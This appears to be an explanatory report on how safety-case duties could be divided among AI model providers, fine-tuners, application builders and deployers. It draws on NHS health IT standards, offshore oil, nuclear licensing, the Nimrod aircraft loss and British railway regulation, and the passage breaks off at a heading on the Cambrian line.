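# Dividing safety-case duties among AI developers, deployers and those who modify models

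## What a safety case is, and why a chain of firms complicates it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Firms in nuclear power, aviation, petrochemicals and defence write them, usually before a major decision such as whether to build, buy or license a system. A reviewer examines the argument before anyone acts on it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to a reaction against fixed design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that these rules gave companies too little reason to assess the safety of their systems as a whole.

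According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), several leading AI developers refer to safety cases in their risk management frameworks, but few organisations have adopted them in earnest, and experts dispute whether they suit general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks).

An AI product usually passes through several organisations. One trains the model, another may retrain it on its own data, another builds an application around it, and another uses the application. This sequence is called the value chain. "Upstream" means nearer to the training of the model, and "downstream" means nearer to its use. Each organisation knows things that the others do not, and it is unclear which of them should have to argue that the product is safe.

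### Claim, argument and evidence

An emergency department might use a program that reads a nurse's notes on a newly arrived patient and proposes how soon a doctor should see that patient. In this example, which uses invented figures, the safety case claims that no more than three of every 1,000 urgent patients will end up in the routine queue. The argument is that an urgent patient ends up there only if the program rates the patient too low and the nurse who checks the rating lets it pass, so the rate of harmful errors is the rate of low ratings multiplied by the share of them that nurses miss. The evidence is a test on old records, in which the program under-rated 2 in 100 urgent patients, and a study of nurses at work, who caught nine in ten of the low ratings. Multiplying 0.02 by 0.1 gives 0.002, or two patients in 1,000, which is within the limit.

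The test results were not enough on their own, because someone has to explain why an error rate of 2 in 100 is tolerable. That explanation depends on the nurse. It also depends on the setting, since the old records came from adults and the nurses in the study had time to read. Buhl and colleagues therefore count scope, the conditions under which the argument is valid, as a component of every safety case, alongside objectives, arguments and evidence. They also describe a burden of proof, under which the reader should presume the system unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise.

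A safety case differs from a certificate of conformity. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, a protocol for a study of AI in an ambulance service, contrasts safety cases with a compliance-based approach, under which a technology counts as safe once its maker shows that it followed the relevant technical standards. A safety case has to show that the people who wrote it have understood the relevant risks and dealt with them well enough.

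Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. They also acknowledge that critics say safety cases give false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write and a bad one is hard to spot. Most practitioners still consider them effective.

### Arguing, operating and paying

Anyone can write a safety case voluntarily, but the law can also require a particular person or organisation to make the case and keep it true. That party is the duty holder, a concept that comes from the regulation of heavy industry. A regulator then knows whom to ask for the argument, and the duty holder cannot reply that it assumed a supplier had dealt with it.

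England's National Health Service (NHS) divides safety duties for health IT systems between manufacturers and the organisations that deploy their products. The DCB0129 standard requires the manufacturer to assess and reduce the clinical risks of its product. A companion standard, DCB0160, requires the deploying organisation to assess and reduce the clinical risks of using the product on its own premises and with its own staff. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* that a manufacturer's safety case can serve all its customers, but every hospital needs its own assessment.

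Oskrochi and colleagues call both standards legal requirements, but NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes a more qualified duty. An amendment in force since July 2025 replaced a duty to "have regard to" such standards with a duty to comply, and another, in force since February 2026, allows the duty to reach IT suppliers. However, health bodies still need only have regard to the present versions; NHS England expects future revisions to use the stronger powers. A body that must have regard to a standard has to consider it but may depart from it if it has reasons to, which a duty to comply does not allow.

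The duty to argue that a system is safe is separate from the duty to operate it safely, though the two are easily confused. A nurse who uses the triage program must check its ratings carefully and may face discipline if she doesn't, but nobody expects her to demonstrate that the program is safe. The manufacturer may have written an excellent safety case and still have no say in what happens on the ward.

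Liability, the obligation to pay after harm, is also separate from the duty to make a safety case. It arises when someone gets hurt, whereas a firm that fails to write a required safety case is in breach even if no patient is harmed. A firm may also owe compensation without having been required to make a safety case. Members of the UK's National AI Commission, a body set up to recommend how to regulate AI in healthcare, agreed that unclear liability was a significant obstacle to adoption. The government has since accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations, as Robinson (2026) reported in *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*. Clear rules on who pays would give every firm a motive to be careful, but they would not by themselves specify what each firm has to prove beforehand, or to whom.

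### The triage assistant and the firms behind it

Suppose the triage program is an AI product with a typical history. A model provider trains a general-purpose model and supplies it to others. A second firm, the downstream modifier, fine-tunes the model on medical text, meaning it trains the model further on this narrower body of data. An application builder turns the result into a triage assistant. A hospital, the deployer, buys the assistant and uses it under its own authority. Nurses work with the assistant, and the results affect patients.

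| Party | What it controls | What it can see | What it can hardly see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Original training, built-in refusals, timing of updates | Its own tests; the traffic, if it hosts the model | Which ratings reach a patient, and what follows |
| Fine-tuning firm | The medical text and the further training | The model's medical skill before and after | The original training data; the screen on which answers will appear |
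| Application builder | Instructions to the model, the screen, automatic checks | Inputs and outputs in testing; customers' complaints | Why the model answers as it does; how busy the nurses are |
| Hospital | Staffing, training, which patients the assistant covers, the off switch | Near misses, waiting times, outcomes | How the firms upstream made or changed the model |
| Nurses | Whether to accept a rating | The patient in front of them | The assistant's error rate over thousands of patients |
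| Patients | What they tell the nurse | Their own symptoms | Often, that there is an assistant at all |

Firms at the bottom of the table tend to learn of harm, but those at the top have the means to fix its cause. The hospital may notice that the assistant underrates elderly patients with vague symptoms. It can warn staff or switch the assistant off, but it cannot retrain the model. The provider could retrain it but may never hear of the problem.

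Safety specialists have tended to work at one end of the chain or the other. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, describe traditional safety engineering as downstream work, which assesses a system in its context of use. For a self-driving car, that context includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. Research on large models is mostly upstream work, which examines whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb, whatever the application. Buhl and colleagues, for instance, exclude firms that build products on frontier models from their definition of a developer. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) argues instead that a case should cover the whole system in its context, however general the model inside it. That is surely the right aim for the triage assistant, but it leaves open who could write such a case, since no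 party in the table has all the information.

Nurses and patients almost never have a duty to argue that a system is safe, but their behaviour affects the outcome, so someone else's safety case has to include assumptions about it. A nurse at the end of a long shift may confirm a rating without reading it, and a patient may exaggerate pain to be seen sooner. The builder or the hospital has to estimate how often such things happen and design for them, because nurses and patients will not submit evidence themselves.

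### Handing over a claim

No firm can make the whole safety case alone, so each argues for its part and states its assumptions. A supplier shows that its safety claim holds if a certain assumption, called a condition of use, is true. The next party must then make that assumption true and show that it is. The supplier's claim is established only when both parties have done their part.

In the triage chain, the model provider might claim that its model refuses dangerous requests and answers clinical questions sensibly, provided that nobody retrains it heavily and a professional checks any medical answer. Buhl and colleagues include a similar condition in a specimen safety case. It leaves a margin for a year of improvements in prompting and in the software around the model, and for further training, measured against 10% of the computing used in the original training. Once that margin is used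 up, the developer must prepare a new case.

The fine-tuning firm has retrained the model, so the provider's condition on retraining applies to it. It must either show that it stayed within the limit or test again whether the refusals survived. It cannot make a professional check the answers, so it passes that condition on. It also adds its own claim that the model underrates the urgency of no more than 2 in 100 urgent patients, provided that the notes resemble those in its tests.

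The application builder can make part of this true by design. Its software rejects children's records and doesn't place anyone in a queue until a nurse confirms the rating. The builder wants to claim that no more than three urgent patients in 1,000 go to the wrong queue. If 2 in 100 urgent patients are rated too low, nurses can miss at most 15% of those errors, because 0.02 × 0.15 = 0.003. The builder therefore makes it a condition of use that nurses catch at least 85% of them. The hospital then has to show that its own nurses achieve this on its own rota, both day and night. A study in which nurses at another hospital caught 90% is encouraging but not enough to show this.

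Health software already has a procedure for this. Shahidipour (2026), in *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971*, describes "transferred risk control measures", precautions that the manufacturer identifies but leaves to the deployer. The manufacturer must hand over its safety case report, which lists them, and the hospital must assess and implement them. The *Clinical Referral clinical safety case report*, written for an NHS referral standard, lists 34 potential hazards. It classes nine of them as implementation issues and transfers them to whoever puts the standard into practice. The procedure assumes a manufacturer and a deployer, but the triage chain has two more firms upstream of the manufacturer. In focus groups that NHS England held in 2025, participants named AI governance as one of the critical gaps in both standards.

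A handover can fail because nobody writes down the provider's assumptions. The builder then has to guess them, and may be wrong about something as basic as how much retraining the model's refusals can withstand. This is usual with large AI models. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, conclude that customers would benefit from component safety cases, which cover one part of a system and which the buyer can rely on when arguing that the larger system is safe. They also conclude that frontier developers do not currently supply them. Even in a mature field, the information that firms pass on depends on the rules in force. Shahidipour points out that ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk, allows a manufacturer to keep its risk file private and disclose only the remaining risks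 in the manual or on the label.

In the NHS, both the manufacturer and the deployer of a digital product have a written duty to produce a safety case, but no central body checks that they do. Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025 and received 204 replies. Among the deployed products for which they obtained assurance data, 17.3% had both safety cases and 70.1% had no documented assurance. Missing paperwork does not prove that a product is dangerous. The survey also cannot show how often hospitals ignored conditions that a supplier had stated, because the 70.1% lack the supplier's safety case as well as the hospital's. But it does show how little a written duty achieves without central checks. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* summarises the researchers' later search for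 causes. They found poor understanding of the standards, immature governance and ineffective assurance processes. They also found that hospitals treat the role of clinical safety officer, the clinician who oversees this work, as an extra task for people with other jobs. The organisations had about one full-time officer each on average, and the free-text replies suggested that even this overstated the time available.

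A may also be true at the handover and later become false. Suppose that after a year of mostly good advice, the nurses come to trust the assistant and catch only half of the ratings that are too low. The error rate rises to 0.02 × 0.5, or ten patients in 1,000, which is more than three times the limit, even though the software has not changed. An update by the provider can also push the rate over the limit. If the share of under-ratings doubles to 4 in 100, nurses who still catch nine in ten will miss four patients in 1,000. The hospital's evidence about its nurses is still accurate, but it no longer supports the claim. For this reason, safety engineers expect a safety case to be maintained throughout a system's life. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds that work on safety cases for AI alignment, meaning whether models pursue the aims their developers intend, seldom treats them this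 way.

A handover can also miss dangers that neither party thought to claim or assume anything about. For example, the hospital's record system might cut off long notes after a fixed number of characters. The assistant would then rate only part of the patient's history, and the patient could wait in the wrong queue even though each system worked as its maker promised. This is an interface hazard, a danger that arises where two organisations' systems meet and that neither organisation controls alone.

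Any scheme for dividing safety duties along a chain, in AI or in an older industry, therefore has to answer four questions:

1. Who argues? Someone must hold the duty to make the case, for a part or for the whole.
2. How are conditions passed on? Each A has to reach the party that can make it true, in a form that the party can check.
3. Who must react to change? When a model, a workplace or a use shifts, someone must notice that an argument has lost its footing, and reopen it.
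4. Who sees the total risk? Each firm may keep its own share small while the shares add up, or combine, to something that none of them has assessed.

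## Offshore platforms, nuclear sites and the Nimrod aircraft: naming one party to answer for the whole

The simplest way to decide who must make the safety case is to make one organisation responsible for the whole system, including the parts it buys from others. Britain does this for offshore oil and gas installations and for nuclear sites, but not for railways, where several companies each hold a duty. Three organisations worked on the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft, but none of them made sure that the whole case was sound.

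### Piper Alpha and the platforms around it

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen, operated by the oil company Occidental. On the evening of 6 July 1988, a pump that handled condensate, a liquid made up mainly of propane, stopped and would not restart. The night shift seems to have turned to the standby pump, knowing that its planned maintenance had not yet begun. They probably did not know that other workers had removed its pressure relief valve under a separate permit and fitted a blank cover in its place. Macleod and Richardson explain in *Piper Alpha* (2018) that suspended permits went to the safety office rather than the control room, and that staff filed them by trade rather than location. The public inquiry concluded that as little as 30 kg of condensate had probably leaked past the cover. The condensate exploded at about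 22:00.

Much of the fuel for the fire that followed came from other platforms. Oil from the Tartan platform, which Texaco operated, flowed to Claymore, another Occidental platform. The combined oil joined Piper Alpha's export pipeline to a terminal in Orkney. A valve on that pipeline at Piper Alpha seems not to have closed tightly, so oil from the other two platforms ran back towards Piper Alpha, poured out of the broken pipe and burned around the high-pressure gas lines. The gas line from Tartan burst at about 22:20, and two more burst over the next hour. The disaster killed 167 people, two of them rescuers.

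Tartan began shutting down oil production at about 22:40, and Claymore at about 23:00. Macleod and Richardson judge that closing the oil lines sooner would probably have made a difference, but that nobody could have emptied the gas lines in time. They also think Piper Alpha was doomed once the first gas line burst, which would have left its neighbours about 20 minutes to act. The first explosion had cut communications between the platforms. The crews on Tartan and Claymore could see the fire but did not feel they had the authority to stop production without instructions from shore, according to Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*.

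The backflow was an interface hazard that no single control room could remove. But the boundary between companies explains only part of the delay. Claymore had the same operator as Piper Alpha, yet it shut off its oil about 20 minutes later than Texaco's platform did. Making one company responsible does little good in an emergency unless the people at the controls have the authority to act.

### Lord Cullen's remedy

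The government appointed Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, to lead the public inquiry. His report of November 1990 made 106 recommendations. The first was that the law should require the operator to submit a safety case to the regulator for each of its installations (Thompson and Taylor, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, 2018).

John Wakeham, the energy secretary, summarised the findings for Parliament on the day they were published (Hansard, 1990). Cullen found that Occidental's senior managers had been too easily satisfied about safety. Government inspectors had visited the platform regularly and found faults. In September 1987 an accident there had killed a contract rigger and exposed weaknesses in the permit and handover procedures. Occidental was fined, but the weaknesses remained ten months later. Cullen thought the inspection system had given too little weight to auditing how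 the company managed safety.

Cullen therefore wanted the operator to make the argument and the regulator to test it. In a later debate, recorded in Hansard (1991), Wakeham reported Cullen's reasoning that a regulator cannot be expected to take over the continuing management of safety, because for all practical purposes that remains with the operator. Wakeham added that detailed rules could never cover the variety of conditions on offshore installations and would get in the way of better techniques.

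The first regulations took effect on 31 May 1993. By the end of November 1995 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, had accepted 225 safety cases for existing installations and refused none, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*. HSE accepted many of the cases only after the companies had committed to major improvements, so it seems to have used its power to refuse mainly for bargaining.

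### Who owes what offshore today

Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, the duty holder for a production installation, such as a platform that extracts oil or gas, is currently its operator. For a non-production installation, such as a mobile drilling rig, it is the owner. "Owner" here means whoever controls the installation's operation or is entitled to control it, so the duty depends on control rather than legal title.

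The duty holder's safety case must show that the company has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, assessed the risks and taken suitable measures against them. It must also show that the company has an adequate management system and arrangements for audit, and that it manages its contractors satisfactorily. A rig moves from job to job, so its owner must identify the major hazards of every operation the rig can perform. Under the regulations, the plant whose failure could cause a major accident includes computer programs.

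For oil and gas, HSE and the Secretary of State jointly decide whether to accept the safety case. The operator of a production installation must submit it at least six months before operation begins, and the owner of a rig at least three months before moving the rig into place, unless the regulators allow less time. The installation may not operate until they accept the case. The duty holder must then follow the procedures the case describes, review it thoroughly at least every five years and submit any material change for approval. If the regulators direct a revision and reject the revised version, they can suspend the case, and the installation must stop operating.

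An independent verifier also examines the equipment on which safety depends. The duty holder must record any reservations the verifier has about the inspection scheme and take them into account when submitting the safety case. Regulators therefore do not have to rely only on the company's judgement of its own equipment.

Other companies keep duties of their own:

- **The licensee**, which holds the right to extract the oil or gas, must make sure that any operator it appoints is capable of the job. It must also take all reasonable steps to see that the operator does it.
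- **The well operator** answers for the well. It must have an independent examiner check the well's design and condition, and must usually notify the regulators at least 21 days before work on a well begins. If they object, the work may not start.
- **Contractors** do not write a safety case for the installation. They remain responsible for their own employees, and separate regulations require the people working on an installation to cooperate with its duty holder.

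Each offshore installation has one duty holder, but responsibility for the dangers of drilling can still fall to two companies. When an oil company hires a drilling rig, the rig's owner makes the safety case for the rig, while the oil company is often the well operator. Under the 2015 Regulations, work on a well never counts as a material change to the installation's safety case. A separate notification covers that work, and the well operator must give the duty holder a copy.

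When a contractor departs from the safety case, the duty holder has a defence to any resulting offence if it can prove that someone else broke the duty to cooperate and that it had itself taken all reasonable precautions. The law thus expects the duty holder to supervise others closely, but not to guarantee their conduct.

Installations may need a further document for a combined operation. This arises when an activity on one installation serves a purpose relating to another and could materially affect the risk to people on either of them or to the environment. A drilling rig working alongside a platform is a typical example. The duty holders can agree a joint notification, and one of them must send it to the regulators at least 21 days beforehand. If the regulators find the precautions insufficient, none of the installations involved may operate until the regulators are satisfied.

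It is unclear whether this rule would have covered the oil that reached Piper Alpha. Tartan was exporting its own oil through a shared pipeline, which is not obviously an activity for a purpose relating to Piper Alpha. Today, Piper Alpha's operator would still have to identify backflow as a hazard in its own safety case, because backflow could cause a major accident. It would also have to arrange with Texaco for a rapid shutdown of Tartan's production, which it could not stop itself.

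### Why a nuclear licensee cannot hand over its duty

On a British nuclear site, the licensee, the company that holds the site licence, must make the safety case. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) explains in its guidance for inspectors, *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), that the licensee cannot delegate overall responsibility for safety to contractors. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 requires the licensee itself to comply with the licence. The licensee can contract out work and make the contractor pay for mistakes, but it still has to answer to the regulator.

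This would achieve little if the licensee did not understand what its contractors were doing. ONR therefore expects it to be an "intelligent customer", a buyer that knows enough to judge what it is buying. The licensee must recognise when work is needed, specify it, set suitable standards, supervise it, and evaluate the result before accepting it.

Suppose a licensee pays a consultancy to analyse what would happen if a reactor's cooling pumps failed. The licensee's staff must know whether the consultants are qualified, whether the method is appropriate, and whether the data and assumptions are correct for this plant, even if they could not do the calculations themselves. They must also understand the limitations of the work and be able to challenge it. When the regulator asks about the safety case, the licensee should be able to lead in presenting the argument rather than leave that to the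 consultants.

The staff who do this need not all be direct employees. ONR accepts contractors who have become part of the licensee's organisation, if they train and work under its arrangements. But the licensee has to consider what would happen if they left, especially where only one person or firm has the necessary skill. ONR says that decisions about contractors contributed directly to the Buncefield oil depot fire of 2005 and the Deepwater Horizon explosion of 2010.

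Under both the nuclear and offshore rules, a company's competence must be established before it receives the duty. ONR's guidance on safety management prospectuses explains that ONR will not grant a licence until it is satisfied that the applicant has an adequate management structure, safety arrangements and resources. The offshore rule is looser because it leaves the first check of an operator's capability to the licensee.

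### Arguing for a reactor before there is a site

The company that designs a reactor knows most about it but often won't run it. Britain's voluntary Generic Design Assessment lets the designer make the case for a reactor before anyone has chosen a site or, in some cases, found a buyer. ONR examines safety and security, and the environmental regulators examine waste and discharges.

1. **Agreeing the scope.** The vendor and the regulators settle which design they will assess, what the vendor will submit and when. The vendor sets up the organisation it needs to answer questions.
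2. **Assessing the fundamentals.** The regulators examine the main safety claims and look for any obstacle that could prevent the design from being acceptable in Britain. A vendor may choose to end the process here, with a statement of the regulators' findings but no final acceptance.
3. **Assessing the detail.** The regulators test the arguments and evidence against a fixed version of the design. If they are satisfied, ONR issues a Design Acceptance Confirmation and the environmental regulator issues a corresponding statement.

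Neither document permits anyone to build. A company that wants to build the reactor still needs a site licence, a safety case for that site and ONR's permission to begin safety-related construction. The company can start from the generic case, but it has to make that case's assumptions true.

Some of the assumptions concern the site. The vendor does not know where the reactor will stand, so it designs for a stated range of conditions, including earthquakes, floods and temperatures. Hypothetically, its cooling calculations might assume that the sea never gets warmer than 26°C. A licensee on a coast where the water may reach 28°C would then have to show that the accepted design still provides enough cooling at that temperature, or change the design.

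Other assumptions concern how people will run the plant, for example that staff will test a valve every three months or notice an alarm within a certain time. The licensee must build these conditions into its maintenance schedule, training and staffing. Besides the vendor's list of assumptions, the licensee receives a list of "assessment findings" from ONR. These are unresolved matters that ONR judged suitable for the future licensee to resolve because they depend on the site, the choice of equipment or the operating arrangements.

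The designer has to pass on its knowledge of the plant along with the documents. ONR uses the term "responsible designer" for an organisation formally responsible for keeping detailed knowledge of the systems that matter for safety. According to ONR, that organisation may hold much of the knowledge about a new plant before construction. The licensee needs a plan for acquiring this knowledge, so that its own capability grows and the designer's role shrinks as the project moves towards operation. The designer may advise for decades, but ONR always regards it as an external resource, not as part of the licensee's core capability.

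This arrangement is close to a component safety case, because the vendor makes an argument that a later buyer can use. But that argument covers only the design. When ONR accepted Westinghouse's AP1000 and Hitachi-GE's boiling water reactor in 2017, nobody yet had to show that a working plant was safe, and the British plants planned for them never went ahead.

### The safety case that nobody owned

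On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod surveillance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The fire most probably started when fuel touched a hot-air duct. The aircraft's safety case, completed the year before, should have dealt with this danger.

Three organisations shared the work on the Nimrod's safety case. BAE Systems, the manufacturer responsible for the design, identified and assessed the hazards in the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team commissioned this work and was responsible for the finished case. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review*, a government-commissioned report that the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave published in October 2009, called the safety case a ["lamentable job from start to finish"](Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*).

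Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's criticisms, including that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". An open hazard still needed work, and an unclassified one had no risk rating. The two percentages cannot be added because some hazards were both, including H73, the risk of fire around the hot-air duct. At handover meetings in 2004 the company nevertheless gave the ministry's team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had completed the task properly.

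Either the ministry's team or QinetiQ could have discovered the gap by reading BAE Systems' reports. Haddon-Cave found that the ministry's team had not read them carefully and had failed to act as an intelligent customer at any stage. QinetiQ had not read them either and had never clarified what its role as adviser required, yet it supported the sign-off. Each organisation could rely on the others to check its work. BAE Systems' *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009) accepted full responsibility for failings in how the company had applied its own procedures, and apologised for them.

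The ministry was formally responsible for the aircraft's airworthiness, and its project team signed off the safety case, but it lacked the capacity to do the job. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* lists a loss of technical skills, pressure to save money and the reduction of airworthiness management to a part-time duty among the organisational problems that the review examined. Many of those involved also assumed that an aircraft with more than 30 years of service must be safe, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. They did not reconsider whether the aircraft was safe even after a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, XV227, in November 2004.

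The ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010, and its rules make named senior officers personally answerable as duty holders for the aircraft under their command. This makes it harder to lose track of who is responsible within a project team, but an officer may still lack the engineers needed to find an error in a manufacturer's report.

### Whether any AI firm could answer for the whole

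Naming a single duty holder prevents some gaps that dividing the work would leave. But this depends on someone knowing enough about the whole system to notice a gap and having enough control to close it. If no one does, the law can still name a duty holder, but the result may be a safety case that misses serious hazards, as the Nimrod's did.

Of the parties in the triage chain, the hospital looks most like a nuclear licensee, because it runs the place where harm would occur. The intelligent customer test shows how similar the two are.

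| What the buyer must do | Nuclear licensee buying a safety analysis | Hospital buying the triage assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise when work is needed | Its staff understand the plant's safety case | It can see delays and near misses, but may not know that the model has changed |
| Specify the work | It writes the specification | It usually chooses among finished products |
| Set standards | It sets standards for methods and staff | It can limit missed urgent cases, but has little say over training |
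| Supervise | It oversees the contractor, on and off the site | It has no access to the firms that trained and modified the model |
| Evaluate and accept | It can challenge data and assumptions | It can test ratings on its own patients, but can hardly check the provider's evidence |

More clinical safety officers would help the hospital with some of this, but it would still lack bargaining power. A nuclear licensee commissions work and can refuse to pay for it, whereas a hospital is one small customer of a firm that may supply the same model to thousands of others.

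The application builder is better placed to test the whole product because it puts the parts together. It could probably act as an intelligent customer towards the fine-tuning firm if its contract gave it access to the test results. But it cannot set the hospital's rota, and it depends on the model provider for evidence about the original training.

The model provider has the most technical knowledge and could play the part of the reactor vendor. However, a vendor designs for one purpose and a defined range of sites, while a general-purpose model may end up in a hospital, a law firm or a toy. The owner of a drilling rig can manage the duty to identify the hazards of every operation the rig can perform, but for the provider of a general-purpose model, the list would have no clear end. The provider also could not hand over a complete understanding of its product, as a reactor designer is supposed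 to, because nobody can yet fully explain why a large model gives the answers it does.

The closest match to an offshore operator is a developer that uses its own model internally, for example to write its software. It controls the model's training, the working environment and the people who supervise the model, and it can stop the work without asking anyone else. It still could not fully explain the model's behaviour, but no other organisation would hold a missing part of the safety case.

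In a longer chain, a law could try to create the capable party that the rule requires. It could let a hospital use the triage assistant only after the hospital had shown that it could judge its suppliers' evidence, much as ONR tests an applicant for a site licence. Many hospitals would fail this test unless they shared specialists. The law would also have to make the upstream firms disclose that evidence to the hospital.

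## Britain's railways: several duty holders and the dangers between them

Until 1994 one state-owned company, British Rail, ran both the trains and the track in Britain. Under privatisation, a new company, Railtrack, took over the track and signals in April 1994, and about 25 private companies took over the passenger trains over the next few years. Unlike an offshore operator, which answers for its whole platform, no company now controlled enough of the railway to answer for all of it. If a driver passed a red signal, the cause might be the driver's training, which the train company provided, or the position of the signal, which Railtrack chose.

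### Who accepted the safety cases

*The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994* required a safety case from every company that ran track, trains or stations. The Health and Safety Executive accepted Railtrack's case, and Railtrack then accepted the train companies' cases, at least 28 days before the companies began to operate. If Railtrack refused a train company's case, the company could appeal to the Secretary of State, and it could treat an unreasonable delay as a refusal.

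HSE accepted a case only if the whole argument for health and safety satisfied it. Railtrack had to decide only whether a train company's arrangements, combined with everyone else's, would let Railtrack meet its own safety duties. The company's precautions against scalding its catering staff, for example, might not concern Railtrack. HSE received a copy of each case Railtrack accepted, but the regulations did not require HSE to approve it.

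On 5 October 1999 a commuter train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in west London and hit an express head-on, killing 31 people. Drivers had passed the same signal at red several times before, so the crash raised doubts about Railtrack's signalling as well as the train company's driver training. It also made it hard to defend Railtrack's role in accepting train companies' safety cases. Railtrack earned most of its income from those companies, and it had a conflict of interest whenever its own equipment was part of the danger.

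The government changed the rules before the public inquiry, again led by Lord Cullen, had reported. *The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 2000* (2000), in force from 31 December 2000, gave HSE every decision on whether to accept a safety case. A train company now sent its case to HSE and Railtrack at the same time. Railtrack obtained an independent assessment, examined the case and sent HSE a recommendation, which was still limited to Railtrack's own duties. HSE had to consider the recommendation and give reasons if it did not follow it.

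The new rules used the track company's knowledge but did not let it make the decision. An AI regulator could likewise ask a model provider whether a customer's planned use suits the model, without letting the provider decide. The provider would know a good deal about whether the use was suitable, but it would also have a financial interest in the sale.

In 2006 the law stopped requiring safety cases for running a railway. *The Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006* (ROGS) require a safety management system instead, which is a company's documented arrangements for finding and controlling its risks. On the main line, a train company needs a safety certificate based on this system, and Network Rail, which replaced Railtrack in 2002, needs a similar authorisation. The regulator is now the Office of Rail and Road (ORR). The regime is still current, and ORR's *ROGS*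 page lists a guide to the regulations dated 21 July 2026. Signalling suppliers still write safety cases for their equipment because engineering standards require them.

### The duty to cooperate

According to ORR's *Duty of cooperation/dispute resolution*, no single organisation is responsible for the safety of the whole railway. Each company is responsible for its own activities, and the railway's safety depends on their combined actions.

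Regulation 22 of ROGS requires companies to cooperate. If two transport operators' activities affect each other, each must give the other whatever help it needs to comply with the regulations. The same duty covers contractors working on an operator's premises or equipment. When one operator acts to make a shared system safe, the others must cooperate as far as is reasonable.

According to RSSB, the rail industry's safety and standards body, these rules assume that the whole system should be safe if every company manages its own part safely and cooperates when asked. RSSB finds that the duty to cooperate has worked well at clearly defined interfaces, such as the one between track and train, but has been less effective at getting companies to share data openly. This limitation is serious because a company can ask for help only with dangers it knows about, and it may need another company's data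 to discover them.

### Handing a hazard to another company

ROGS also require operators to assess their risks and, on the main line, to apply "common safety methods". The risk assessment method comes from a 2013 EU regulation that Britain kept after leaving the EU. It sets out how companies should deal with interface hazards when one of them plans a significant change.

Suppose a train company wants to introduce trains whose motors might disturb the electrical circuits that detect trains on the track. A disturbed circuit could show an occupied stretch of track as empty. The train company controls the motors, and Network Rail controls the circuits.

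1. **Identifying the hazard.** The company that wants the change, known as the proposer, coordinates the work. Here that is the train company. It must identify the hazards at the interface jointly with Network Rail.
2. **Recording it.** The proposer keeps a hazard record. This lists each hazard, where it comes from, the measures against it, the assumptions behind them and the company in charge of controlling it.
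3. **Transferring it.** If the best remedy is to modify the circuits, the train company cannot carry it out. It can transfer the hazard to Network Rail, but only if Network Rail agrees. The train company may not mark the hazard as controlled until Network Rail has evaluated the risk and everyone concerned has agreed on the solution.
4. **Reporting a failed remedy.** Any company that finds a measure inadequate must tell the proposer, which informs the company responsible for the measure. That company must then warn everyone affected, including users of the same measure elsewhere, as far as it knows of them.

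The third step guards against a handover like the Nimrod's, with many hazards still open.

If the companies disagree, the proposer must find an adequate solution. The train company cannot use the method to make Network Rail modify its circuits, so it might have to fit filters to its motors or keep the new trains off certain routes. It could also argue that Network Rail was breaking its duty to cooperate.

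ORR will settle such a dispute only as a last resort, after the companies have tried the industry's own procedures, including meetings between senior managers. ORR (2018) promises to decide within four months of receiving all the information it has requested, and it publishes its decision. In a dispute about safety, it considers whether the companies have assessed the risks properly, followed relevant standards and good practice, and controlled the risks as far as is reasonably practicable.

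### Conditions that travel with the equipment

A signalling supplier may sell the same product to many railways without knowing exactly how each will use it. EN 50129, the European standard for the safety of electronic signalling, therefore requires the supplier's safety case to list "safety-related application conditions". These are conditions of use for whoever installs, operates or maintains the product.

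An axle counter, for example, counts the wheels entering and leaving a stretch of track, and treats the track as empty when the two counts match. If staff reset the counter while a train is on that stretch, it will wrongly show the track as empty. The supplier might therefore claim that the counter is safe as long as staff confirm the track is clear before every reset.

RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by the Rail Accident Investigation Branch, describes three kinds of safety case under the standard:

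- **A generic product safety case** covers a reusable product, such as the axle counter.
- **A generic application safety case** covers a set of products combined for one type of use, such as a signalling system for rural lines.
- **A specific application safety case** covers one installation, such as the signalling on a particular line. It has separate parts for the design and the physical installation.

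Whoever writes the larger case must account for every condition in the smaller ones. The designer of the rural signalling system could satisfy the axle counter's condition by preventing a reset until a train has passed slowly through to check the track. Otherwise the designer must add the condition to its own list, and the next party faces the same choice. If no designer can satisfy a condition, the railway itself must include it in its staff instructions and training.

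### The missing speed restrictions on the Cambrian line

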